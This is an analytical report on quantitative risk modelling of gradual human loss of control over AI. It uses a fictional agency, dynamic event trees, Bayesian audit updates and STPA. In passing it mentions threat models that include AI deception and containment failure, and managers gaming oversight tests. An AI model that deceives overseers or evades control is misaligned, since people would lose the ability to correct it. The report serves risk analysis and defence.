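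The threshold also measures errors rather than control. An agency with an accurate AI but no staff able to question it would stay below 6 per cent indefinitely, so the rule would never prompt a correction.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI agent systems, of which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This suggests that people had frequent opportunities to correct the agents, but it does not show how often they used those opportunities well.

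The chance that a correction works is harder to estimate. Chohlas-Wood assumes, for a simulation, that a reviewer fixes 80 per cent of the real errors that an AI tool has pointed out and 50 per cent of those the reviewer must find unaided. Other analysts can use these figures mainly as a plausible range. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, includes a study of court records in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but the 70 per cent figure does not show how many of the other decisions were improvements.

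*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. This supports the agency example's rule that reviews become less likely to succeed as $h$ falls, but not that the probability of success exactly equals $h$.

All this evidence concerns individual cases, but in the agency example a successful review has to restore a whole office's ability to judge cases, which may take new staff, training and money. The closest evidence would be records of organisations that tried to rebuild a lost skill, and an analyst would have to collect them one by one.

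### The point of no return

An experiment could find an institution's point of no return only by pushing institutions past it. Analysts can instead calculate the point from equations, as Huang and Vishnoi did for a single learner, but the result depends on those equations and on how good the AI is.

Azevedo derives a different threshold from a quality target. The smallest share of the AI's outputs that people must review is

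$$\frac{\text{required quality} - \text{AI's quality}}{(1 - \text{AI's quality}) \times \text{share of errors that reviewers catch}}$$

If the agency requires 80 per cent of decisions to be correct, and the AI is right in 55 per cent of cases while reviewers catch 65 per cent of its errors, then they must review at least 85 per cent of outputs. An analyst could measure every term in the formula, but it gives only the amount of review needed for acceptable quality, which may be less than the amount needed to keep control. Once the AI is right in 80 per cent of cases, the formula requires no review, and the agency could dismiss every reviewer.

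Such thresholds also vary between systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, the first needed human review of 39 per cent of its work and the second 30 per cent. An office able to review 35 per cent would meet the target only with the second system.

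Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends formal procedures, training in stating probabilities, and panels of experts with varied backgrounds. It also suggests asking experts for a range instead of a single number and drawing values from that range in thousands of simulated runs.

Workshop participants thought that useful estimates require people who know both the field and AI, and that few people do. Some proposed using skilled general forecasters, or AI models instructed to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI models is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that the analyst is assessing. The objection is especially strong here, since the risk model is supposed to measure how much judgement people have handed to AI.

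### More parameters, less knowledge

An analyst may be tempted to make the model more realistic by adding parameters, such as staff morale or the quality of appeals. Each one needs an estimate, and so does its relationship with every other parameter. With $n$ parameters there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is ten for five parameters and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models simply assume the parameters are independent, an assumption that analysts can rarely justify.

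Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the agency's decline is fast and a 50 per cent chance that its managers respond badly, and that it loses control if and only if both happen. If the two are independent, the chance that it loses control is 25 per cent. If budget cuts cause both, that chance can be as high as 50 per cent, even though each is still 50 per cent likely on its own.

Extra detail can also multiply error. If each probability in a chain is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product of five is typically wrong by a factor of about five and the product of ten by about nine. If all the errors are in the same direction, the factors are 32 and 1,024. The program prints every answer with the same number of digits, however large the error. Workshop participants doubted that complex models are worth building on such sparse data, and Touzet and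 colleagues warn against giving a figure extra weight because it looks precise. Detail is worthwhile when it replaces a guess with something the agency can count, such as the number of trained reviewers.

### Five checks, in order

The analyst should test the program's arithmetic before its assumptions, because an error in the first can look like a finding about the second.

1. Add up the probabilities. After ten years, the agency's matrix puts 0.509 on loss of control and 0.491 on the other three states, which makes one. A total below one means that the program has lost a branch. A total above one means that the outcomes of some branching overlap. If the analyst adds a 0.1 chance that managers postpone the review at 0.60 and forgets to reduce the other two chances, the total is 1.1 after two years.

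2. Refine the grid. The analyst halves the time step or the width of the cells and runs the model again. A sound estimate moves less each time. The estimate from the faulty agency tree, which gave every grid line a fixed chance of correction, shrank towards zero instead.

3. Bound the pruned probability. The analyst adds the program's running total of dropped probability to the estimate to get an upper limit. The check fails when the dropped amount is large compared with the answer. An estimate of 0.001 with 0.01 dropped could be eleven times too low.

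4. Vary the thresholds. Lowering the agency's threshold for loss from 0.20 to 0.19 cuts the probability of loss by year 10 from 0.51 to 0.38. Nothing important has changed. One group of agencies now crosses the line about five weeks after the ten-year mark instead of exactly on it. A jump like this means that the analyst is reading the result at an edge and should report the whole curve or the average time to loss, which moves only from 13.7 to 13.8 years.

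5. Run rival laws of motion. With the same reviews, the constant, accelerating and slowing declines compared earlier give a probability of loss by year 10 of 0.51, 0.65 and 0 respectively. One year of data cannot tell these declines apart, so it cannot support any single figure.

Azevedo models another rival law, in which quality drifts down steadily while also moving at random. Without reviews, the average time to reach the threshold is still the distance divided by the drift, which for the agency is $0.60/0.10 = 6$ years. But if the random movements have a standard deviation of 0.10 over a year, about one agency in five reaches 0.20 by year 4, while under constant decline none does before year 6.

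The fourth and fifth checks are forms of sensitivity analysis, which Jackson and colleagues recommend partly because no one can yet test these models against real outcomes. If a large change in one input barely changes the result, an error in that input matters less. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers.

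### Testing parts of a model with no past catastrophes

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody has a record of institutions permanently losing control to AI, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Jackson and colleagues do not solve this problem, but one partial remedy they propose is to test the parts of the model separately.

In the agency example, checking the forecast takes more agencies and more time than checking the speed of decline. An analyst would need to follow about 280 similar agencies for six years to check, to within five percentage points, the forecast that 24 per cent of agencies lose control by year 6. To check the speed of decline, one agency could plant 400 wrong decisions at the start and 400 more two years later. If the true decline were 0.10 a year, the estimate would fall between about 0.07 and 0.13.

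Analysts can test other parts of the model on old records. Chohlas-Wood used two years of SNAP records to fit a model that predicts payment errors, and held out a third year to evaluate it. An agency could do the same with its own past reviews if it recorded their outcomes.

### Several models instead of one

Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field should expect to use several models with different assumptions. Weather forecasters already combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well.

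Suppose the agency gives equal weight to the accelerating, constant and slowing declines. It sets up a pilot office without reviews, where staff initially catch 80 per cent of planted errors. Under the three laws, staff would catch 55, 60 and 61 per cent after two years. If they actually catch 220 out of 400, or 55 per cent, the weights become 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. The average probability that a similar agency with reviews loses control within ten years then rises from 0.39 to 0.62.

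The agency should still report the separate results, because an average of 0.39 could come from three models that all give 0.39 or, as here, from models that give 0.65, 0.51 and 0. Jackson and colleagues treat such differences as informative because they show which assumption matters most.

The weights also depend on which models the analyst included. If all the models omit the same factor, such as a supplier changing default settings, their agreement is not evidence that the factor is unimportant.

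### Updating after an audit

The same reasoning can update the agency's position. Suppose a regulator has no test results and knows only the Markov model's probabilities for year 4. An audit then turns up a serious error that the staff had approved. Suppose that audits find such an error in 20 per cent of agencies at 0.80, 50 per cent at 0.60 and 80 per cent at 0.40. These chances are the likelihoods of the finding, and Bayes' rule combines them with the earlier probabilities:

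$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{finding}) = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{state})\,P(\text{state})}{\sum_{s} P(\text{finding} \mid s)\,P(s)}$$

| Level of $h$ | Before the audit | Likelihood of the finding | Product | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 0.416, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability of losing control within four years is 0 for an agency at 0.80, 0.6 for one at 0.60, and 1 for one at 0.40. The chance of loss by year 8 was therefore $0.6 \times 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.384$ before the audit. After the audit it is $0.6 \times 0.29 + 0.46 = 0.634$, or 0.635 using the unrounded probabilities.

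A clean audit would have lowered the chance of loss to 0.21. The size of the update depends on how well the audit distinguishes between the states. With likelihoods of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the actual finding would have raised the chance only to 0.46. An audit of final decisions alone might be equally likely to find an error in every state, because a better AI can make up for weaker reviewers. The result would then leave the probabilities unchanged.

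Reactor engineers face a similar problem, because a plant's instruments rarely give complete information about its condition. The Dynamic System Doctor, a program based on the cell-to-cell technique, uses the available readings to estimate the probability of each value that the instruments cannot measure, along with upper and lower bounds. It also ranks the faults that could explain the readings. A dynamic event tree can then start from that estimate to forecast what the plant will do next.

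The regulator's calculation follows the same two stages, estimating the present state and then running the model forward. But an engineer can calculate the likelihood of a pressure reading given a leak, whereas the regulator must judge how often audits find errors at each level of $h$. A trial of the audit at agencies that also run planted tests would improve that judgement. Neither method can detect a condition that the analyst left out, because a state that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

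### Ranking interventions

Several models may give different estimates of a risk but rank the interventions that reduce it in the same order. Jackson and colleagues regard this agreement as a good sign.

The table gives the average number of years before the agency loses control under four versions of the model. The first three differ only in the law of decline. The last has a constant decline but assumes that reviews work better when trouble is obvious, so their chance of success is $1-h$ instead of $h$.

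| Version of the model | No change | Halve the speed of decline | Add a third review at 0.30 | Raise each review's chance of success by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant decline | 13.7 | 27.3 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| Accelerating decline | 9.5 | 19.0 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| Slowing decline | 19.2 | 38.5 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Reviews work better late | 15.3 | 30.7 | 48.8 | 22.0 |

Halving the speed of decline beats improving the reviews in every version of the model, so the model supports that ranking if cost is ignored. It does not support a ranking for the third review, which is far ahead of the other two measures in the last version but behind at least one of them in every other version. Judging by the table, the first evidence to collect is whether reviews succeed more often in mild trouble or in obvious trouble, because knowing this would do more to settle the choice of measure than a better estimate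 of the speed of decline.

Chohlas-Wood's simulation supports a similar conclusion. Under its main assumptions, using a statistical risk score alone to choose cases for review costs about seven times as much as combining the score with AI-generated warnings. The exact ratio depends on assumptions about an AI tool that nobody has yet tested on SNAP cases. The combined approach stayed cheaper across a wide range of these assumptions, but the finding applies only within that range.

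The agency model can't predict when control will be lost, because declines that look the same in the first year lead to average times to loss between 9.5 and 19.2 years. It also can't show that an agency is safe. If a regulator allowed the AI system only where the chance of loss within ten years was below 10 per cent, an agency with the slowing decline would pass, but one with either of the other two declines would fail by a wide margin.

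## What is lost when gradual change becomes an initiating event

Analysts of AI risk rarely track a quantity such as $h$ over time. More often they describe a chain in which something happens, safeguards fail and harm follows. They can fit a gradual loss of control into this form by choosing a moment to call the start. The resulting chain is easier to draw and explain than a dynamic tree, but it leaves out much of what determines the outcome.

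### Gradual loss written as a chain of events

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) fits six catastrophic risks into one template of hazard, event and consequence. A biological attack suits the template well because the release of a pathogen is clearly an event. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is humans losing autonomy.

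Displacing human labour could take decades, and Chin writes that this risk lacks a single defining event. The template also fits geopolitical risk poorly, since the entry under "event" is that any event could be the trigger. The poor fit does little harm here because Chin assigns no probabilities and uses the chains to consider where people could intervene. For gradual loss of control, Chin mostly proposes intervening downstream, in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs, because few people would want to stop useful AI at the source.

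The form of a scenario matters more once someone assigns it a probability. In the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, an assessor writes a scenario for each risk, starting with an initiating event. Each later step is a discrete change, such as crossing a critical threshold. The assessor then estimates how likely the whole scenario is within a stated time frame, using nine bands that range from about even odds to less than one in a trillion.

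The framework does have terms for slow change. "Accrual" means that small harms add up to a large one, and "entrainment" means that people adapt their practices until they rely on a system. In one example, diagnostic software makes biased diagnoses, which accumulate while doctors reorganise their work around it. Assessors may estimate such effects with a simulation, so they could use a dynamic model here. But Wisakanto and colleagues expect structured expert judgement to be the usual method for steps that involve society.

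A bow-tie model posted as a preprint in June 2026 goes further and gives a single probability for loss of control over an advanced AI that acts as an independent strategic agent. This loss is the model's central event, with a fault tree of causes leading into it and an event tree of consequences leading out. Each of six threats, such as deception by the AI, has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. The model multiplies each threat's starting probability by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds the six products. The median result is 12.8 per cent by 2070, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4.

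The inputs don't justify such a narrow interval. The chance that containment fails, 0.6, comes partly from accounts of a role-playing game in which someone pretends to be an AI and talks a guard into releasing it. Many other values are marked as not directly stated in any source. The simulation also draws every input independently, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The same formula would give 4 per cent if every input were at the bottom of its stated range and 30 per cent if every input were at the top.

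The model's structure is a bigger problem for gradual disempowerment. It places the marginalisation of humans on the consequence side, in the same category as extinction, so people can lose their influence only after an AI has escaped control. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence while every AI does what its operators asked, and the 12.8 per cent doesn't cover that path.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* against estimating probabilities for loss of control, because there is no agreed way to break it into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature. They also set aside fault trees, event trees and bow-ties, partly because these methods assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

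### The agency as a fixed tree

The agency example fits the event form easily. The initiating event is that the agency starts handing its decisions to the AI, and the two reviews are the safeguards.

| Review at 0.60 | Review at 0.40 | End of the path | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | – | control kept | 0.60 |
| fails | works | control kept | 0.16 |
| fails | fails | control lost | 0.24 |

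The figure of 0.24 is correct as the chance of an uninterrupted fall, but a reader will probably mistake it for the chance that the agency loses control. In the dynamic tree, under the same rules, that chance is 0.384 within eight years and 0.509 within ten.

### A probability with no date

The chance of loss is 0.24 by year 6, zero before then, and different by every other even-numbered year. Using Wisakanto and colleagues' nine bands, an assessor with a five-year time frame would put the agency in the lowest band, while one with a six-year time frame would put it in the highest. A stated time frame therefore improves on a bare probability, but the assessor still needs a model of timing to fill it in.

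Leaving out time also changes which remedies look worthwhile. Adding a third review with a 0.30 chance of success lowers the fixed tree's figure from 0.24 to 0.168, and raising each review's chance of success by 0.10 lowers it to 0.15. Halving the speed of decline leaves it at 0.24, because the agency still passes the same two reviews with the same chances of success. In the dynamic model, halving the speed doubles the average time before loss from 13.7 years to 27.3, a larger gain than either of the other measures gives. A manager who relied on the fixed tree would see no benefit in slowing the decline.

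### Recoveries that start another decline

In the fixed tree, a successful review ends the sequence. For a reactor this is often reasonable, because the crew shuts the plant down, engineers repair the pipe, and the next break is a separate accident. At the agency, the AI keeps deciding cases after a successful review, so the cause of the decline remains and $h$ starts to fall again from 0.80. On average, an agency goes through 4.2 declines of about 3.3 years each before it loses control, with a 0.24 chance of losing control in each decline.

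An analyst could try to fix this by giving the initiating event a frequency. Averaged over the years before loss, an agency begins a new decline 0.305 times a year. Multiplying by 0.24 gives 0.073 losses a year, or one in 13.7 years, which is correct. But the 0.305 figure depends on how long each decline lasts, and so on how well the reviews work.

The frequency of a pipe break doesn't depend on whether the emergency cooling later starts. But at the agency, better reviews make the initiating event more frequent, because an agency that recovers sooner begins its next decline sooner. Raising each review's chance of success by 0.10 increases the frequency from 0.305 to 0.345 a year. Someone who looked only at the frequency would think that better reviews had made matters worse.

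The label "works" also omits how much of $h$ a review restores. Suppose a successful review restores $h$ to 0.70 instead of 0.80. The next review then comes only one year later, when $h$ has fallen to 0.60. The probability of loss within ten years rises from 0.51 to 0.64, but the fixed tree still gives 0.24. Partial recovery is probably normal for an institution, because new reviewers take a long time to train.

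### Feedback and the level reached

Fault trees and event trees cannot loop back to an earlier point, so they cannot represent even an operator repeating a step after failing at it. Prescott, Wood and Ziccarelli (2022) list this limit of conventional PRA in *Dynamic and Classical PRA Coupling using EMRALD and SAPHIRE*. Analysts can add some effects of time by hand, such as the probability that someone restores power within four hours, but they have to know in advance which times matter.

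Suppose managers who hold a review and find nothing wrong feel reassured and let more of their experienced staff go. After each failed review, $h$ falls twice as fast until a later review works. An agency can now lose control in year 4 instead of year 6, and its probability of loss within ten years rises to 0.61. The fixed tree is unchanged because reviews still happen at the same levels.

An event tree partly accounts for the condition of the system, since each branch probability depends on which earlier safeguards worked, but the agency's odds also depend on how long everything took. The fixed tree uses failure probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 only because someone worked out the level of $h$ at each review beforehand. If a busy year delays the review due when $h$ is 0.60 until $h$ is 0.50, that review fails with probability 0.5 and the chance of an uninterrupted fall becomes 0.30, even though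 the tree has the same branches.

An analyst working from the records of many agencies would find that about 46 per cent of reviews fail. Using this average for both reviews gives a 0.21 probability that both fail, instead of 0.24. The average is too low for the later review because more reviews take place at 0.60 than at 0.40.

### An event that someone has to define

Analysts can estimate how often pipes break because plants run normally for long periods with occasional breaks. But once an agency has started delegating, the event "delegation begins" has a probability of one, so it no longer distinguishes an agency in good condition from one about to lose control. The problem is worse for a whole society, because there is only one case, so nobody can count how often such a process begins.

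The analyst can avoid this by choosing a later threshold and treating its crossing as the initiating event. In the agency example, several thresholds are possible, and they give very different impressions of the same risk.

| Chosen initiating event | Average frequency a year | Chance of loss afterwards | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ falls to 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| $h$ falls to 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.60 | 0.073 |
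| The review at 0.40 fails | 0.073 | 1 | 0.073 |

The top row describes a common event that usually ends well, and the bottom row describes a rare one that always ends badly. The values in the last column match only because a single dynamic model produced every number. If one group of experts judged the frequency and another the chance of loss, their answers could be inconsistent, and moving the threshold could change the total.

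The moment $h$ crosses 0.60 counts as an event only because someone chose that threshold, unlike a pipe burst, which happens whether or not anyone has defined it. Chin's event, "AI displaces human labour", is vaguer still. It could mean the first office to close its junior posts or the point at which most people can't earn a living, and each reading needs its own frequency and later branches.

### The case for using an event anyway

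There is a reasonable defence for treating gradual change as an initiating event. Chin adopts a standard definition of an event as an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", and a slow shift in who does the work meets it. Laws and contracts also need triggers, because a rule against gradual decline is not enforceable. An enforceable rule might require an agency to act "when staff can overturn fewer than 60 per cent of decisions".

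A fixed tree also takes an afternoon to build, and a minister can check it by hand. To write it, the analyst has to name each safeguard and ask what happens if it fails. The losses described so far come from comparing two models of an invented agency. Real inputs are so uncertain that a fourfold error in the assumed speed could matter more than the choice of tree. This is why experts at the workshop on AI risk modelling doubted the value of complex models built on sparse data.

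Regular updating removes part of the problem. If an agency redrew its tree every year from the measured level of $h$, its tree at $h = 0.40$ would show one remaining review and a 0.6 chance of loss, the same as in the dynamic model. So the fixed tree describes the next few safeguards well when the agency's present condition is known. It fails as a forecast over many years, where declines repeat and speed matters, and the debate about gradual disempowerment mostly concerns such long forecasts.

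### How slow cracks become a rupture frequency

The best precedent for starting an event tree with a slow process comes from nuclear engineering. Many pipe breaks begin as tiny cracks that grow for years. Engineers use Markov models to estimate a rupture frequency from this growth, and that frequency becomes the first entry in an ordinary event tree.

A simple version gives each weld four states: sound, cracked, leaking and ruptured. Inspections can find a crack and return the weld to sound, and leak detectors give the crew another chance to repair it. Suppose, with invented rates, that a sound weld cracks once in 1,000 years. Inspectors find and repair cracks at a rate of 0.45 a year, while cracks turn into leaks at 0.05 a year, so one crack in ten leaks. Crews repair leaks at a rate of 9.9 a year, and leaks become ruptures at 0.1 a year, so one leak in 100 ends in a rupture. The long-run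 rupture frequency of the weld is

$$0.001 \times \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.45} \times \frac{0.1}{0.1+9.9} = 10^{-6} \text{ a year}$$

A plant with 1,000 such welds would have a rupture about once in 1,000 years on average. In the model, if inspections stopped, the frequency would climb over several decades towards ten times that value. The Markov model can therefore show the benefit of inspecting a pipe before it breaks. The event tree that uses the model's rupture frequency can't, because it begins with "the pipe breaks".

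The four states resemble the agency's levels of $h$, and inspections resemble its reviews. But the precedent depends on conditions that institutions don't meet. Plants contain thousands of similar welds, engineers have records of cracks and leaks, and laboratory tests show how fast cracks grow. Most importantly, a rupture is a sudden physical event that ends the slow process and gives the event tree a natural starting point. The agency's decline has no such event and ends when $h$ reaches a value the analyst chose.

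### Returning dynamic results to a fixed tree

Organisations that already use fixed trees will want to keep them, so they need a way to feed a dynamic model's results into those trees. The simplest is to convert the agency's average time to loss into a constant rate of 0.073 a year and use that as an initiating event frequency.

| Loss of control | Dynamic tree | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| by year 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
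| by year 6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| by year 10 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| by year 20 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The constant rate is almost exact at ten years but badly wrong at four. It would suit comparing long-term risks but would cause a false alarm at an agency that had just started. A safer method is to build a separate tree for each period. The probability of loss would then be 0.24 in year 6, 0.144 in year 8 and 0.125 in year 10.

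Prescott and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to connect EMRALD, which simulates random histories, to SAPHIRE, the fixed-tree program that the NRC uses for its plant models. They considered having EMRALD call a SAPHIRE fault tree in the middle of a history, convert the resulting probability into a rate and draw a random failure time from it. They rejected this because the conversion is valid only if the failure rate is constant, and because a fault tree also includes failures to start, when the simulated history may already be past the point where those could occur.

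The method they found workable keeps the two models separate. The dynamic model runs first and records which components have failed. The analyst marks those components as failed in the fixed model, solves it again and multiplies the two results.

Suppose a plant is damaged if A fails, if B and C both fail, or if B and D both fail. With invented failure probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02 for A, B, C and D, the probability of damage is about 0.0017. If C failed in the dynamic run, the failure of B alone is enough to cause damage, and the probability rises to about 0.011. Prescott and colleagues regard this approach as useful for particular scenarios, such as external hazards in which operators have to act, but not for estimating a plant's overall risk. They had tested only the underlying software, and they warn that a later change to either model can break the combined result.

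They also describe a case closer to the agency's, in which a plant loses its service water when both of its alternating pumps fail. A dynamic model represents the switching between pumps more realistically, so an analyst could use it to calculate the frequency of this loss for the fixed tree. The same approach would suit an institution whenever the slow process leads to an event distinct enough to count.

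### Erosion inside other trees

An analyst can also avoid making the gradual loss an event at all. Erosion then changes a branch probability in a tree that starts from something else. Suppose that once in ten years a faulty software update makes the AI stop thousands of payments by mistake, and that staff contain the damage with probability $h$. The frequency of an uncontained incident is

$$0.1 \times (1-h)$$

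a year. At $h = 0.80$ this is 0.02, or once in 50 years. At $h = 0.40$ it is 0.06, or about once in 17 years, although the supplier's software is no less reliable than before.

If $h$ falls without interruption from 0.80 to 0.20 over six years, the average of $1-h$ is 0.5, so the agency should expect 0.30 uncontained incidents. An analyst who assessed the agency only at the start and assumed no change would expect 0.12. The chance of at least one such incident is 26 per cent with the erosion and 11 per cent under the analyst's assumption.

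This use of $h$ has three advantages. The incident has a date, so its frequency can be estimated from the supplier's records. The calculation needs neither a threshold for loss nor a point of no return, the two inputs with the weakest evidence. It also shows managers the effect of a small decline, whereas a model that counts only final loss shows them nothing until that loss occurs.

The form matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which years of erosion determine how much damage a sudden shock does. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, has the same form. Traders had spent years moving to automated systems before one large sell order set off an abrupt fall in American share indices. The fall briefly erased almost a trillion dollars in value, and the indices rebounded within half an hour.

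Neither case resembles a decline without a shock. An agency whose AI works smoothly could lose all its reviewers without an incident, and this calculation would never show a harm. Kulveit and colleagues include that case in their description of gradual disempowerment. Treating erosion as a modifier is the most defensible way to represent slow loss of control in a conventional PRA, but it therefore covers only part of the concern.

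### What the dynamic model also loses

A dynamic tree doesn't have to start with a dramatic event, but it still needs an end state, and people disagree about what that is. Carlucci and colleagues note that some researchers reserve "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. The definition can affect the result more than the tree does. If the agency counts as having lost control when staff can overturn fewer than half of the decisions, even briefly, the ten-year probability is 0.87 instead of 0.51.

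Permanent loss is even harder to model. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". In the agency example, permanence is assumed because the lost state has no exit. A real agency at 0.20 might hire staff, restore paper files or end its contract, and the model provides no way to estimate how likely that is.

Dynamic models also omit states that nobody listed. A parliament might transfer the agency's work to a private contractor, leaving $h$ undefined because no agency staff handle the cases. An analyst could quickly add this as one branch of a fixed tree, but adding it to a dynamic model takes more work because the new state also needs its own drift and its own rules for review and recovery.

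AI makes surprises of this kind more likely. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing the risks of modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists unforeseen risks among the framework's weaknesses, along with the danger that ready-made categories and examples will anchor assessors' thinking. The agency's setpoints could have the same effect. Once a diagram shows reviews at 0.60 and 0.40, experts may debate their odds and never ask whether the ministry could abolish the reviews.

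People also respond to the model. A regulator who requires a review at 0.60 gives managers a reason to report 0.61. They could plant easier errors in the tests without falsifying anything, and no review would start while the true share fell to 0.20. In the earlier version, 30 per cent of agencies had broken tests by accident. Here that percentage would grow because the regulator had adopted the model, and many agencies would be affected at once. A fixed tree with the same trigger has this weakness too, and following the variable through time does not remove it.

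### Looking at control loops without probabilities

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an organisation as a set of controllers, each of which must keep some process within safe limits. An accident happens when the controllers fail to do so, even if every part works as designed. This view of accidents suits a gradual loss of control much better than a list of component failures does.

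The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, including who can act on what and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions and the circumstances that could produce them. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a full description of an unsafe action names the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard.

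For the agency, one such description is that managers (the controller) fail to hold (the way it goes wrong) a review of the arrangement (the action) when the planted tests report 0.70 but the true share is 0.45 (the context), leaving staff unable to correct wrong decisions (the hazard). The analyst then asks how this could happen. Staff may have learned to recognise the planted cases, managers may believe that a low rate of reversals means the AI is accurate, or the rules may allow a review only after a reported crossing.

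This routine finds the broken tests that a tree based on $h$ alone would have left out. It needs no initiating event or probabilities. The analyst can turn each finding into a requirement, such as having an outside body design the planted tests.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. Working from public safety frameworks and laws, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the published rules name someone who may expand an agent's deployment but nobody who may reduce it. Reviewers check each change to the code, but the rules assign no one to watch for drift in the policies behind those checks. If deployment can be expanded but not reduced, humans could plausibly lose control gradually, and an event tree would include this mechanism only if someone had already thought of it. The findings concern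 what companies publish, and Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have people responsible for these tasks internally.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a related method, examines how ordinary variations in daily work can combine into a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues conclude from it that routine variation can gradually make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent. In the agency, reviewers might skim their cases in busy weeks, and managers might later base the normal caseload on those weeks.

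These methods don't estimate how likely anything is. An agency can't tell from a list of 50 gaps which to close first, or whether to spend its budget on better tests or more staff. With the dynamic model, it can at least compare these options under stated assumptions. Different analysts would also draw different control structures from the same documents, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They regard the methods as a way to open these judgements to checking.

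An analyst can first use STPA to find the feedback loops, the missing controllers and the ways a test can give misleading results, then use those findings to choose the state variables and branching rules of a dynamic tree. The order matters because simulation can't reveal a feedback loop that the analyst left out of the model.

STPA also has a gap when applied to whole societies. Barrett and colleagues developed their framework for a simple loop with one controller, and they list systems with no single controller among the cases it doesn't yet fully address. Unlike an agency, whose managers can hold a review, an economy has firms, voters, courts and governments that act on one another, and nobody whose job is to keep human influence above a safe level.
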